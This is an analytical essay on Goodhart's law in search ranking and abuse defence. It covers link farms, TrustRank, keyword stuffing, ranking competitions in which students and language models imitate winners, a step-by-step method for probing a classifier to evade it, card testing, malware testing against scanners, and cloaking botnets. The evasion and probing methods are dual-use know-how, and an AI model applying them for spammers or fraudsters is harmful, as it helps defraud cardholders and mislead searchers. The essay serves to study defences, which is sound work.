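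Treating discrepancies as random describes search spam poorly, because spammers create them on purpose, mostly for pages where G is low. The later paper *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also leaves out malicious players. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a broader scheme by Manheim and Garrabrant with four versions of the law, all of which can be illustrated with incoming links. The page with the most links probably owes some of them to luck (the regressional version). An extraordinary number of links may mean something different from a large number, for example when every site that uses a company's software displays a logo linking to the company (extremal). Giving a page more links doesn't make it more helpful (causal). People build links because the search engine counts them (adversarial).

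Spammers can ruin a ranking signal even if no honest page changes. Suppose 100 pages on a topic have more than 50 incoming links each, and 90 of those pages are helpful. Spammers then build more than 50 links to each of 200 worthless pages. Now 300 pages have that many links, and only 30% of those pages are helpful.

### Word counts

Many search engines have measured relevance with some form of TF-IDF, which Farooq describes as a sum over the words in the query:

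score = Σ TF × log(number of pages / number of pages containing the word)

TF is the word's share of the words on the page, and the logarithm gives extra weight to rare words. With logarithms to base 10, a word found on 10 of 100 pages has a rarity weight of 1. If "camera" has that weight and makes up 2% of an honest page but half of a spammer's, the honest page scores 0.02 and the spammer's scores 0.5, which is 25 times as much. The spammer has little control over the rarity weight, because it depends on everyone else's pages. He can either repeat a few words to rank for one query, which is keyword stuffing, or dump many unrelated words on the page to match many queries, which works best when the words are rare.

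One place for such words was the keywords meta tag, a list in the page's code that visitors don't see. Stuffing it was easy and put off no readers, and Farooq notes that search engines now usually ignore meta tags because of the spam. Visible text is a little harder to abuse because repetitive text drives readers away, but spammers have got round this by printing words in the same colour as the background.

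Search engines also credit a page with the words that other pages use when they link to it. The page's owner doesn't write those words, but the people who link to the page can agree to use the same ones. By 2006, such links had made a Google search for "miserable failure" return pages about George W. Bush and Michael Moore.

### Links and link farms

PageRank gives page p the score

r(p) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ r(q)/L(q)

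where N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. One way to picture this is a person who clicks a random link on each page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there.

A page with no incoming links still gets (1 − d)/N from the random jumps. Call this amount b. Now suppose a spammer creates 1,000 pages that nobody links to, each with a single link to a target page. This is a *link farm*. Every farm page passes on 85% of its score, so the target gets

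b + 0.85 × 1,000b = 851b.

The spammer can raise the target's score further by linking the target back to all the farm pages. If t is the target's score and s is the score of each farm page, then s = b + 0.85t/1,000 and t = b + 850s. Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = 851b + 0.7225t, so t = 851b/0.2775, or about 3,067b. The target now has about 3,067 times the score of a page with no incoming links, even though no outside website links to it.

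Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Link Spam Alliances* works out the best structures for such farms and shows that spammers who connect their farms can all gain. For example, suppose two spammers each have a farm of 1,000 pages, and their targets link only to each other. Each target's score t then satisfies t = 851b + 0.85t, so t is about 5,673b, which is 85% more than either could get alone.

### TrustRank and fake identities

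A link farm gets its whole score from the random jumps, because every new page, however worthless, receives b. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proposed with Jan Pedersen of Yahoo in 2004, sends the random jumps only to a small set of seed pages that people have vetted. In the formula, the term (1 − d)/N becomes (1 − d) times the page's share of the jumps, which is zero for every page outside the seed set. Trust spreads from the seeds along links, shrinking by 15% at each step and dividing among all the links on a page. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so little trust should reach spam. A farm with no links from outside scores zero, however many pages it has.

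To attack TrustRank, a spammer needs links from pages that already have some trust. Farooq lists several tricks that would provide them. Spammers post links in the comments of unmoderated blogs, slip them into web directories, and buy expired domains that other sites still link to. They also build "honey pots", pages with useful information that attract legitimate links and contain hidden links to the spam.

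Suppose an amount x of trust reaches the target in one of these ways. If the target links only to one accomplice page, which links straight back, the target's score rises to x/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6x. Another 999 accomplices would add nothing. A spammer can therefore still inflate a score under TrustRank, but the amount depends on how much trust he can obtain, and pages he creates himself supply none. The drawback is that a good new site also scores zero until a trusted page links to it.

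TrustRank treats certain pages as special from the start. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a useful ranking needs some such special treatment to resist fake identities. They studied reputation functions, which turn a network of links or recommendations into a score for each member. A function is *symmetric* if, like PageRank, it uses only the pattern of links and not who the members are. They showed that no symmetric function can stop members from improving their rank with fake identities, unless it scores everyone the same.

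To prove this, suppose Ann outranks Bob. Bob creates a fake copy of every member and link in the network. The real Ann and the fake Ann now occupy identical positions, so a symmetric function has to give them the same score. Bob controls the fake Ann, so one of his identities now ranks as high as the real Ann. Nobody could copy the whole web, but the link farm shows that much less is enough to manipulate PageRank.

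An asymmetric function can measure reputation from members it already trusts. One such function resists fake identities by scoring each member by the shortest chain of links from a trusted member. If Bob creates fake identities, honest members don't link to them, so every chain to a fake passes through Bob and the fakes are always further away than he is. TrustRank is also asymmetric, but it doesn't resist fakes because it adds up trust from every chain, including those that loop through an accomplice. The shortest-chain score, however, ignores a lot of evidence, so a page with a link from one trusted page scores the same as a page with links from a hundred.

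### Copying what wins

Search engines can also score how closely a text resembles natural prose. Natural prose contains many common words such as "the" and "of", which a list of keywords lacks, and it spreads its words more evenly than a repetitive text. Researchers measure this evenness as *entropy*, which is zero for a page that repeats a single word. A spammer can score well on both measures by copying someone else's prose, which Farooq calls scraping. Because search engines often penalise duplicates, some spammers rephrase what they copy, which he calls article spinning.

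Honest authors imitate successful pages too, but on the live web it is hard to tell which changes are a response to rankings. Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and colleagues at the Technion in Israel therefore organised competitions. For the first, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, recruited 52 students as authors. The competition had 31 queries and eight rounds, and five students competed on nearly every query. Each student wrote a text of up to 150 words, saw how all the competitors' texts ranked, and could revise before the next round. High ranks earned extra credit in a course. The students weren't told how the ranking function worked. It was a machine-learned model that combined measures of relevance and text quality. It penalised texts that human judges considered keyword-stuffed and put outright copies last.

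First place changed hands often. Most students never held it for more than three rounds in a row, and nobody won more than 11 of their 24 matches. The losers who later won had made their texts more like those of earlier winners, often gradually. A loser's use of the query's words moved toward the winner's, rising if it had been lower and falling if it had been higher. Over the rounds, use of the query's words generally increased and entropy often decreased, which suggests that the texts became more repetitive.

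Raifer and colleagues also tried to predict new winners from how each text had changed, especially relative to the last winner. Their best model, which had no information about the ranking function, correctly labelled 87.8% of texts as winners or losers. Labelling every text a loser would have been right 75.3% of the time. The comparison of texts over time covers only losers who eventually won, so it is better evidence that imitation worked than that most students tried it.

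They also gave a theoretical reason to imitate the winner. Suppose all the texts an author could write lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the ranking function has a single peak. If a text at 0.2 loses to one at 0.6, the peak must be above 0.2, so the losing author should move their text towards the winning one. Since changing a text takes a little effort, they should move it only to the nearest point where the peak could be. The winning author has no reason to change their text. Real ranking functions usually have more than one peak, but authors who know nothing about the function may still behave as though it had one.

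Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2020), in *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics*, looked for the same behaviour on the real web. They took 9,986 pages that ranked highly for 200 queries in a 2009 collection and found archived versions from 2008 for about three-quarters of them. Pages that rose to first place had become more similar to earlier winners, and pages in general had started to use the query's words more. This evidence is weaker than that from the student competition, because the researchers calculated the rankings themselves and don't know whether the people who wrote the pages cared about these queries. They also chose pages that matched the queries well in 2009, so the older versions would probably match less well even if nobody was trying to rank higher.

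If a search engine mistakenly ranks a bad page first, imitation may soon produce more pages like it. *Driving the Herd* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2021) reports on 240 competitions of five rounds each, in which 100 students took part. In some competitions, the researchers put their own text in first place regardless of its score. For the query "barbados", which sought information on the island's history, a top-ranked text about the Barbados flag gave students a reason to write about the flag. Across the queries, students' texts drifted towards the planted subtopic and became less relevant to the original topic. In other competitions, the planted text used the query's words but didn't answer the need behind it, and the students' texts also became less relevant.

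### When the most relevant page shouldn't always come first

Most ranking methods are based on the *probability ranking principle*, the principle that a search engine serves its users best when it orders documents by their probability of relevance. This is true for a fixed collection of documents under certain assumptions. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that the principle can fail when authors respond to the rankings.

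The following example adapts one of theirs. Of 300 people who search for information about a phone, 200 want its price and 100 want to know how to repair it. Two publishers each write one page on the price, repairs or both. A page on both is worth only 0.9 to a reader, who has to find the relevant part. Each searcher reads only the top result, and publishers earn whatever value their readers get. A search engine that follows the principle puts a page devoted to the searcher's question above a mixed page, and chooses at random between equally relevant pages. The table gives one publisher's earnings. The numbers in brackets apply if the search engine instead puts a mixed page above a price page in 40% of searches for the price.

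| The other publisher covers | Earnings from covering price | Earnings from covering repairs | Earnings from covering both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 | 90 (162) |
| Repairs | 200 | 50 | 180 |
| Both | 200 (120) | 100 | 135 |

Under the principle, both publishers may end up covering the price and earning 100 each, because neither would gain by switching. The people who want to repair their phones then find nothing, and users get a total value of 200 out of a possible 300. One publisher covering the price and the other covering repairs would also be stable, but they are not guaranteed to reach that outcome.

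Under the 40% rule, covering repairs alone is always worse for a publisher than covering both topics. Once repairs-only pages are ruled out, covering both is also always better than covering the price alone. Both publishers therefore write mixed pages, and users get 270. The search engine gives some people a slightly less relevant result, but this gives publishers a reason to write about the rarer topic.

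Ben Basat and colleagues showed that no ranking function does better than the probability ranking principle when there are two topics and each page can cover only one. But the principle can still fail if some publishers write better than others. A publisher who is good at everything may take over the only topic a rival knows, just because she is slightly better at it, and nobody covers the topic she leaves. In the worst case, users get little more than half the possible value. With two publishers, choosing at random between pages of nearly equal quality guarantees users about 59% of that value. These results assume that publishers earn more when users are better served, which isn't true of spammers.

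Search engines can also encourage variety by choosing each result partly for what the results above it lack. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, found that with two common methods of this kind, page authors may keep changing their pages in response to each other indefinitely. They designed other diversifying methods that guarantee a stable state, but found a general trade-off between variety and stability. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), page authors who compete for several queries at once and always make their best response to each other may also fail to reach a stable state, even where one exists.

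### When language models do the writing

Even before the current language models, software could compete with students. In *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2020) entered a program that replaced one short passage at a time, choosing passages that should raise the rank without spoiling the flow of the text. It gained more in rank than the students did and, unlike them, didn't reduce relevance with its edits.

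Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with small language models, which competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 queries. The models imitated winners as people do, and their texts became less varied than the students' had. In one competition among five copies of Google's Gemma 2 with different personas, only about half the texts were distinct by the end. The choice of language model affected the results more than the choice of ranking function. Some of the sameness may come from using the same model for every competitor in a competition, although many real website owners also use the same few models.

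Human judges graded the quality of the top-ranked texts from 0 to 3. The students' winning texts averaged 2.05 to 2.15 and the models' averaged 2.3 to 2.7, though the models' texts were slightly less relevant. Judges often disagreed about the students' texts, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, if software can write better prose than a motivated student at almost no cost, good prose is weak evidence of the effort or knowledge that went into a page.

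These models worked from prompts alone. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on pairs of texts, one ranked high and one ranked low, to make them more likely to write text that ranks high. The trained models beat the prompted ones, including under ranking functions they hadn't been trained on. An author can therefore train a model on one ranking system and use it on another.

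*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a targeted signal loses its value. One language model ranked documents in six areas, including shopping, news and debate. In each of 20 rounds, a program compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and citation density, and picked the five that best distinguished the two groups. A second model then rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to make them more like the top 10% on those five features. A third model judged quality.

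The researchers measured how well a document's closeness to the winning features matched its judged quality, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.018 for books, 0.107 for web pages and 0.068 on average. To check whether rewriting alone caused the drop, they ran three of the areas again with randomly chosen features as targets. The correlation changed by +0.001, +0.014 and −0.036, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the targets were the winning features.

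These changes are small, and the correlation was still positive everywhere after 20 rounds. The winning features became weaker indicators of quality, but the documents didn't generally get worse. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in shopping. The rewriting model was also told to preserve facts and invent nothing, instructions a spammer would have no reason to follow.

### Signals that survive

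The usual wording of Goodhart's law is too strong, because a signal can keep some of its value after it is targeted. Spammers have targeted links for decades, yet PageRank is still among Google's core ranking systems, and words on the page still matter too. In the earlier example, 30% of the pages with more than 50 links were still helpful after the spammers had finished. If only 5% of all pages on the topic are helpful, the number of links is still useful information, though it deserves less weight than before.

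The signals that hold up best seem to be those that are much harder for an undeserving page to get than for a deserving one. Anyone can fill in a meta tag, so it gives a good page no advantage. But a useful guide may get a link from a respected university without its author asking, while the owner of a worthless page would have to deceive someone, pay them or break into the site. He could also write something useful, as the builders of honey pots do, but then at least part of his effort benefits readers. A signal also holds up better if it depends on what other people do, like the rarity of a word across the web, or if whoever vouches for a page has something to lose by vouching for a bad one.

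This advantage can disappear. A link from an established site was good evidence until the site's domain expired and a spammer could buy it. Fluent writing lost much of its value as a signal when language models made it easy to produce.

A search engine can also combine signals, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* suggests that an aggregate of several measures might be more robust than any one of them. This should work best when each signal has to be faked separately, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of restaurant ratings and visits. But a language model can supply the right words, a suitable length and good readability in a single draft, so combining those three signals gives much less protection than combining three that have to be faked separately.

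## How adversaries find out what a system rewards or blocks

To fake a signal, a spammer needs some idea that it counts. He may guess, read about it, or change a page and see whether it ranks higher. The last method is an example of *probing*, which means sending test inputs to a system to learn what it accepts, rewards or blocks. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe probing as using the classifier as an oracle. They add that an attacker who already knows enough about the training data and algorithm may not need to probe.

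Adversaries can get feedback from several places:

| Feedback | What it can reveal | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Position in search results | Whether a page rose or fell after a change | Whether the change was the cause |
| Payment approved or refused | Whether this card works for this purchase | Which rule refused it |
| Account ban | That some behaviour crossed a line | Which behaviour, especially if the ban comes late |
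| Published policy | What the defender objects to | How the defender detects it |
| Leak or court exhibit | Which signals exist | How much weight each one has |
| Other people's experience | What worked recently | Whether it still works |

A search rank tells an adversary more than an approval or refusal does. A spammer whose page moves from 40th to 34th place has a hint that his last change helped, even though hardly anyone will see the page in either position. A fraudster who reduces a purchase from 400 to 350 euros and is still refused doesn't know whether he is closer to an approval. But rankings are noisier, because competitors change their pages too. The spammer also has to wait for the search engine to crawl his page again before a change can have any effect.

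### How many tests an evasion takes

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter, while Lowd and Meek asked how much he could learn by testing it. Their adversary has one item that the classifier blocks, one that it accepts, and an ideal item that he wants to get through. Each change from the ideal makes an item less useful to him. He only needs to find an accepted item that is almost as useful as the best one the classifier would accept, and he can do this without reconstructing the whole classifier.

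This is surprisingly easy if the classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, and if the features can take any value. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. He turns the blocked item into the accepted one, a feature at a time. When the answer flips, the feature he has just changed must matter.
2. He tries values of that feature halfway between a blocked one and an accepted one, then halfway again, until he has an item almost exactly on the border.
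3. He moves this item a known distance from the border and changes each of the other features in turn until the answer flips. The further he has to go, the smaller that feature's weight.
4. He returns to his ideal item and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Suppose a fraud detector gives a fraudster's preferred purchase 16 points and blocks anything above 10, so he has to remove 6 points. With these invented weights and costs, his options are:

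| Change | Points removed | Cost of the change | Cost of removing 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend €100 less | 3 | €100 | €200 |
| Wait another hour | 2 | €20 | €60 |
| Use a shop 100 km nearer the cardholder's home | 1 | €25 | €150 |

Waiting three hours hurts the fraudster less than any other change or combination of changes. The fraudster doesn't know the second column at first but can work it out by testing. Each test halves the range in which a border can lie, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Three features would take roughly 30 tests, and 100 features roughly 1,000.

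Halving doesn't work for an email filter that only checks whether words are present. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a word can affect such a filter's decision may be NP-hard. But if every added or removed word is equally bad for the spammer, a simple search still finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts with a message that gets through and brings it closer to the spam he wants to send. He undoes one difference at a time, or replaces two differences with one, until any further step like this would get the message blocked.

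They tested an improved version of this search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In at least half of the successful runs, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the excess never exceeded 50%. The typical attack on a naive Bayes filter took 261,000 test messages when it could choose from a dictionary of 23,000 words. Limiting it to the 1,000 most common words reduced that to 25,000 messages but raised the number of changed words from 23 to 34. The search failed at the start in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other because it found no feature that changed the filter's classification.

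A program with a test mailbox could send 25,000 messages, and Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer who knew something about filters would need far fewer. The results apply less well to card fraud, where a fraudster may lose a card if a test is refused. The filters also stayed the same throughout each attack, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns about a filter would help against later versions of it.

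### Testing cards and testing malware

Criminals who buy stolen card details often don't know which cards still work. In *card testing*, they make small or automated payments to find out, then use or sell the cards that pass. Criminals who are missing some of the details can use *enumeration*, which Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines as automated testing of payment details through online purchases to guess the full card number, security code or expiry date. Both methods depend on seeing which payments are approved or refused.

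Visa (2026) reported that worldwide enumeration volume was 35% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The company blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous half-year, and fraud losses linked to guessed details fell by 21.4% from the year before. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) had reported a 16% fall for the second half of 2025. Visa has an interest in showing that its defences work, and the number of blocked transactions is a poor measure of success because it also rises with the number of attacks. The fall in losses is better evidence, though some of it may come from criminals switching to other kinds of fraud.

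Fraudsters use card testing mostly to learn about the cards, not about the detector. A successful payment of one euro shows that a card is live, but not whether the bank would allow a purchase of 400 euros. The tests can also expose the fraud. Visa (2025) describes a service that identifies accounts compromised through card testing, so that issuers can secure them before criminals profit from them.

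Malware authors can often test their files without touching the target's systems. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanners such as VirusTotal, which runs each file through many antivirus products, and revise them until nothing detects them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes underground services that do this testing for criminals, and others that disguise a malicious file and guarantee that antivirus software won't detect it. Card fraudsters have no copy of the bank's detector, so they have to test the live one.

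Practising against a detector is less useful if the detector relies on things that are hard to change. Malware authors can easily alter a file's contents, but the program still has to do its damage when it runs. Saul and colleagues combined a standard detector with rules about how programs behave and a language model's analysis of the same behaviour. Over a year of new malware, the standard detector's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while the combined system's stayed at 0.975. However, the malware dated from 2019 and 2020, so its authors could not have tested it against the combined system. The result is therefore better evidence that the system keeps working as malware changes over time than that it resists probing.

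### The attack cycle

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook defended itself against spam, fake accounts and phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords. The system ran 25 billion checks a day. The paper divides each attack into four phases. During *Attack*, the defender hasn't noticed the attack. During *Detect*, the defender has noticed but is still preparing a response, for example by training a new model. During *Defense*, the response is working and the attacker hasn't realised. During *Mutate*, the attacker has realised and is looking for a way round the response, after which the cycle begins again.

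The attacker makes money in Attack and Detect but not in Defense and Mutate. Suppose he earns €1,000 an hour in the first two phases and has running costs of €150 an hour throughout:

| Situation | Hours in Attack and Detect | Hours in Defense and Mutate | Average earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cycle | 10 | 20 | €333 |
| Faster detection | 5 | 20 | €200 |
| Slower discovery by the attacker | 10 | 45 | €182 |
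| Both | 5 | 45 | €100 |

Either improvement on its own leaves the attack profitable, but together they bring its earnings below its costs.

Facebook needed to detect attacks quickly because they could grow quickly. A phisher used each stolen account to message its owner's friends, some of whom then lost their own accounts. In one attack that Stein and colleagues plot hour by hour, the system detected the phishing in the eighth hour, after it had grown from a small set of accounts. Stein and colleagues were willing to give up some accuracy for speed. In their example, a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

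The Defense phase lasts until the attacker notices that something is wrong, so Facebook tried to keep its response secret. It hid a suspected phishing account's messages from the intended victims but left them visible to the sender. This protected the victims immediately without alerting the phisher. Attackers also used "canaries" to check that an attack was still working, and Facebook tried to make these checks misleading.

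To lengthen the Mutate phase, Stein and colleagues recommend features that are hard for the attacker to change, even if others would make the classifier more accurate. Phishers could easily rewrite their messages, but when Facebook began to use IP addresses as a signal, they had to route their attacks through networks of hijacked computers. This raised their costs but didn't stop them, and Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers, which had relied heavily on IP addresses, became less useful.

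### Blocking now or undoing it tomorrow

A later experiment on Instagram came close to measuring how much hidden responses help, which Stein and colleagues hadn't done. In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven and colleagues (2018) studied businesses that people pay to make their accounts more popular. Some of these services log in as the customer and follow thousands of strangers, hoping that some will follow back. Instagram couldn't simply ban the customers, because they also used their accounts normally, so the researchers set a daily limit based on ordinary users' activity and acted only on what exceeded it.

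An experiment on Instagram divided accounts into ten groups, using fixed boundaries that looked random. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram immediately blocked excess follows from one group, let them succeed in another but removed them a day later, and left a third group alone for comparison. The services reacted to the blocking at once by reducing their follows to just below the limit. They then kept testing the limit in a pattern that suggested automated software. They didn't react to the delayed removals.

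The services may have overlooked the removals because they affected so few customers, so DeKoven and colleagues extended the treatment to 90% of accounts, using delayed removal in the first week and blocking in the second. The services again reacted to the blocks but not to the removals.

Instagram kept blocking likes and removing follows for several more months. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks, where the blocking didn't apply, and one did this with a large collection of proxy addresses. Another stopped taking payments and listed everything it sold as "out of stock". A third moved its follows back to the network where Instagram was still quietly removing them.

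This is strong evidence that delay can hide a defence, because it comes from real adversaries and includes a comparison group. But delay also allows some harm before the defence acts. A stranger may follow back on the first day, and that follow remains after Instagram removes the original one. Delay is even less suitable for card payments, because the goods may be gone by the time the bank acts. Delay works best where the defender can undo the damage, or can hide it from victims as Facebook did.

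### Making tests expensive and answers unreliable

Defenders can also make each test less useful. Bursztein, who worked on preventing abuse at Google, recommends that a system delay its feedback and give as little as possible, leaving out detailed error codes and confidence scores. He also recommends limiting how often anyone can test. Payment networks do this with what Visa calls velocity controls, which restrict repeated attempts in a short time.

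A rate limit makes fast probing more expensive, because the spammer has to buy more accounts. If an email service allows 100 tests a day from each account, Lowd and Meek's 25,000 tests would take 250 days from one account but only a day from 250 accounts. If accounts cost €1 each, the limit adds €250 to the spammer's costs. Bursztein notes that widespread use of such limits has helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. A limit's strength therefore depends on how well the defender can make accounts expensive or notice that many of them belong to the same person.

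Another defence is to make some decisions at random. Suppose a bank blocks a certain kind of purchase 70% of the time. One test could easily mislead a fraudster, but if he makes 25 tests and goes with the majority, he will be right about 98% of the time. Meanwhile, the bank lets through 30% of the fraudulent purchases of this kind. Barreno and colleagues likewise say that randomness gives the attacker more work without removing the information, and they think it suits only a few situations. They also suggest sending attackers false feedback, as Facebook's invisible messages do.

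A defender can also keep changing the rule. In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, Mead, Lewris and colleagues at the University of Virginia simulated this with data from a large financial institution. Their simulated fraudster pays $50 for each stolen card and can make up to five purchases with it, each earning $5 or $50. If the detector refuses a purchase, the card can't be used again. The fraudster uses 200 cards, one after another, and learns which purchases to try. The detector is a simple model with three inputs, and the researchers changed its threshold at random after every 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cards, or never.

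When the threshold never changed, the fraudster soon learned the best plan. He captured a smaller share of the possible profit when it changed every 64 cards, and less again when it changed every 32 or 16. Changing it more often than that reduced his share only slightly further, so a bank could get most of the benefit without changing its threshold constantly.

The simulation probably makes the defence look better than it is. The simulated fraudster gives equal weight to all his past results, including those from thresholds that the bank has abandoned. A real fraudster might give more weight to recent results and so adjust faster. The measure also leaves out how much money he steals. If a random change makes the detector more lenient, he may capture a smaller share of a larger possible profit and still steal more. Mead and colleagues also didn't count the genuine customers whose payments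 the bank would refuse when the threshold became stricter.

### Should ranking rules stay secret?

Google has defended secrecy in court. In August 2024, a US federal court found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, as a remedy, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' interactions with qualified competitors, but refused the government's request for a broader set of signals about pages' quality and popularity. The index data include each page's address, its spam score, and the times when Google first found and last crawled it. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing. It supported that request with Elizabeth Reid's affidavit, in which she claimed that fighting spam depends on obscurity.

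She first assumes that spammers would benefit from seeing the scores, and they almost certainly would. In the example of the three-feature fraud detector, a fraudster who saw only approvals and refusals needed about 30 tests. If he could see the exact score, he would need only four, one for the original purchase and one for each feature. A list of spam scores would help a spammer even more, because he wouldn't need to run any tests. General information is much less dangerous. Google already publishes its spam policies, and a spammer who knows that Google counts links from respected sites still has to get those links.

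The argument for secrecy also depends on spammers having no other way to learn the same things. Google's ranking function is harder to probe than Lowd and Meek's filters, because it uses hundreds of factors and competing pages keep changing. But the students in Raifer and colleagues' competition improved their rankings without knowing the function, just by imitating the winners. Secret details can also leak. In 2024, internal documentation that listed thousands of attributes Google can store about pages became public by mistake, though it didn't give their weights. Secrecy therefore can't prevent manipulation, but it seems to make it slower and more expensive, which is valuable.

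It is harder to judge whether the scores would reach spammers. The court ordered Google to share the data with competitors that meet security requirements, not to publish it. Each additional company that holds the scores makes a leak more likely, and a leak could not be undone. But leaked scores would become less useful as sites changed and Google updated its systems.

Secrecy also hurts honest publishers, which Reid's argument leaves out. The owner of a small website that suddenly loses its visitors may not know whether Google's software mistook it for spam or found better pages, so she may pay for changes that make no difference. A large SEO company can run experiments on hundreds of sites and sell what it learns. Hidden rules can therefore favor the people with the most money for probing, some of whom are spammers.

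Keeping a rule secret can make the defender's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who don't know the rule and have to estimate it from examples. It calls the resulting increase in the defender's errors the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions under which it is positive, meaning that the defender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

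The earlier threshold example shows how secrecy can either help or hurt the defender. The defender wants to accept people whose honest scores are 0.5 or above, and people can profitably raise their scores by up to 0.2. Suppose everyone believes the threshold is 0.6. If it is really 0.5, secrecy helps, because people between 0.3 and 0.4 think the threshold is out of reach and don't try, though they would have raised their scores to 0.5 if they had known. If it is really 0.7, secrecy does only harm, because deserving people between 0.5 and 0.7 don't raise their scores enough, while the undeserving would have failed even if they had known it.

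Secrecy also makes it harder to hold a search engine to account. If Google ranked its own services above better ones, outsiders would see the order but not the reason for it. Much of what the public knows about how Google combines its signals came out only because of the antitrust case. But Google could be accountable without publishing live spam scores. Independent auditors could inspect the ranking system in confidence, and Google could tell a site's owner which policy its software flagged the site for breaking, without revealing the score or how it detected the problem. Spammers would learn something from these explanations too, so Google might have to delay them or limit how many each owner can request.

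## What search spammers did after updates and crackdowns

A spammer whose pages stop ranking can repair them, replace them, find another way to make money, or give up. Field studies of spam operations suggest that the choice depends largely on what the defender has taken away.

### Panda and Penguin

Google released Panda, the first of its best-known crackdowns, in February 2011. The update lowered the ranking of whole sites with thin or copied articles, such as content farms. Penguin followed in April 2012 and lowered the ranking of sites whose owners had bought or built links. Google said that Panda noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of US queries, and that Penguin did so for about 3.1% of English queries. These figures don't show how much of what disappeared was spam, or how soon new spam replaced it.

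At first, both updates ran only from time to time, so a site owner who removed bad links might wait months to find out whether it had helped. Penguin also created a new way to attack competitors, since someone could buy bad links to a rival's site to lower its rank. Google gave owners a tool to disown links in 2012, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to run continuously and to ignore bad links instead of demoting the whole site. Google now tells owners that when its systems remove the effect of spammy links, the site permanently loses any benefit the links gave it.

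Ignoring bad links is safer for innocent sites than imposing penalties, but it deters spammers less. Suppose a set of links costs €300 and brings in €1,000 if Google doesn't notice it, and Google notices half the time. If Google only ignores the links it notices, the spammer makes an average profit of 0.5 × €1,000 − €300 = €200, so he keeps buying. If Google also imposes a €500 penalty when it notices the links, he loses €50 on average. But a shop owner would face the same penalty if a rival bought the links to her site and Google noticed them.

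### A botnet under little pressure

In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) studied a spam botnet that was active in the same years, made up of hacked websites under one operator's control. The operator used the sites to push scams up Google's results, at first mainly for searches that had suddenly become popular.

He relied on *cloaking*, showing a search engine's crawler different content from what visitors see. When Googlebot requested a page, the hacked site returned text and images about a popular search, along with links to other hacked sites. It sent visitors who came from Google's results to a scam. Anyone else, including the site's owner, saw the original page, so the owner had little reason to suspect a hack.

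The researchers approached about 40 owners of hacked sites before one sent them the operator's code. They then worked out how the sites fetched updates and downloaded nearly every major version since August 2010, with the programmer's dated notes. These are some of the changes:

| Date | Change in the code |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | Recognises crawlers by the name they give |
| September 2010 | Checks that a visitor really comes from Googlebot's network |
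| October 2010 | Uses a statistical model to set the number of links and images on a page |
| March 2011 | Picks search terms from Google's autocomplete suggestions |
| August 2011 | Alters copied images, for example by inverting them |
| September 2011 | Targets searches for cheap software |
| October 2011 | Redirects visitors from any Google service, because of a change in referrer policy |
| March 2012 | Redirects only visitors from Google's image search |

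Only the note from October 2011 mentions an outside policy change. The code recognised visitors from Google by the *referrer*, the address of the previous page that a browser reports to the next site. Google had just changed how it handled referrers, mainly to protect users' privacy, so the obstacle to spammers was probably accidental. Some other changes look like responses to existing defences. Altered images can get past a check for duplicates, and the check on Googlebot's network stops researchers from posing as the crawler. But the notes don't mention Panda, and the last version came out before Penguin.

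The botnet also gained and lost few sites. It had 695 active sites on average and at most 939, and the researchers saw only 1,497 different ones over nine months. Email-spam botnets, by contrast, could gain and lose thousands of computers a day. Of the sites that eventually left the botnet, 54% had been in it for more than two months. When the researchers warned nearly 70 site owners, only seven removed the code. The operator was also careless. After one update, a third of the sites kept running old code, and he kept sending links to sites he no longer controlled. Wang and colleagues infer that defenders put little pressure on him, since an operator who kept losing sites would have had to keep finding new ones.

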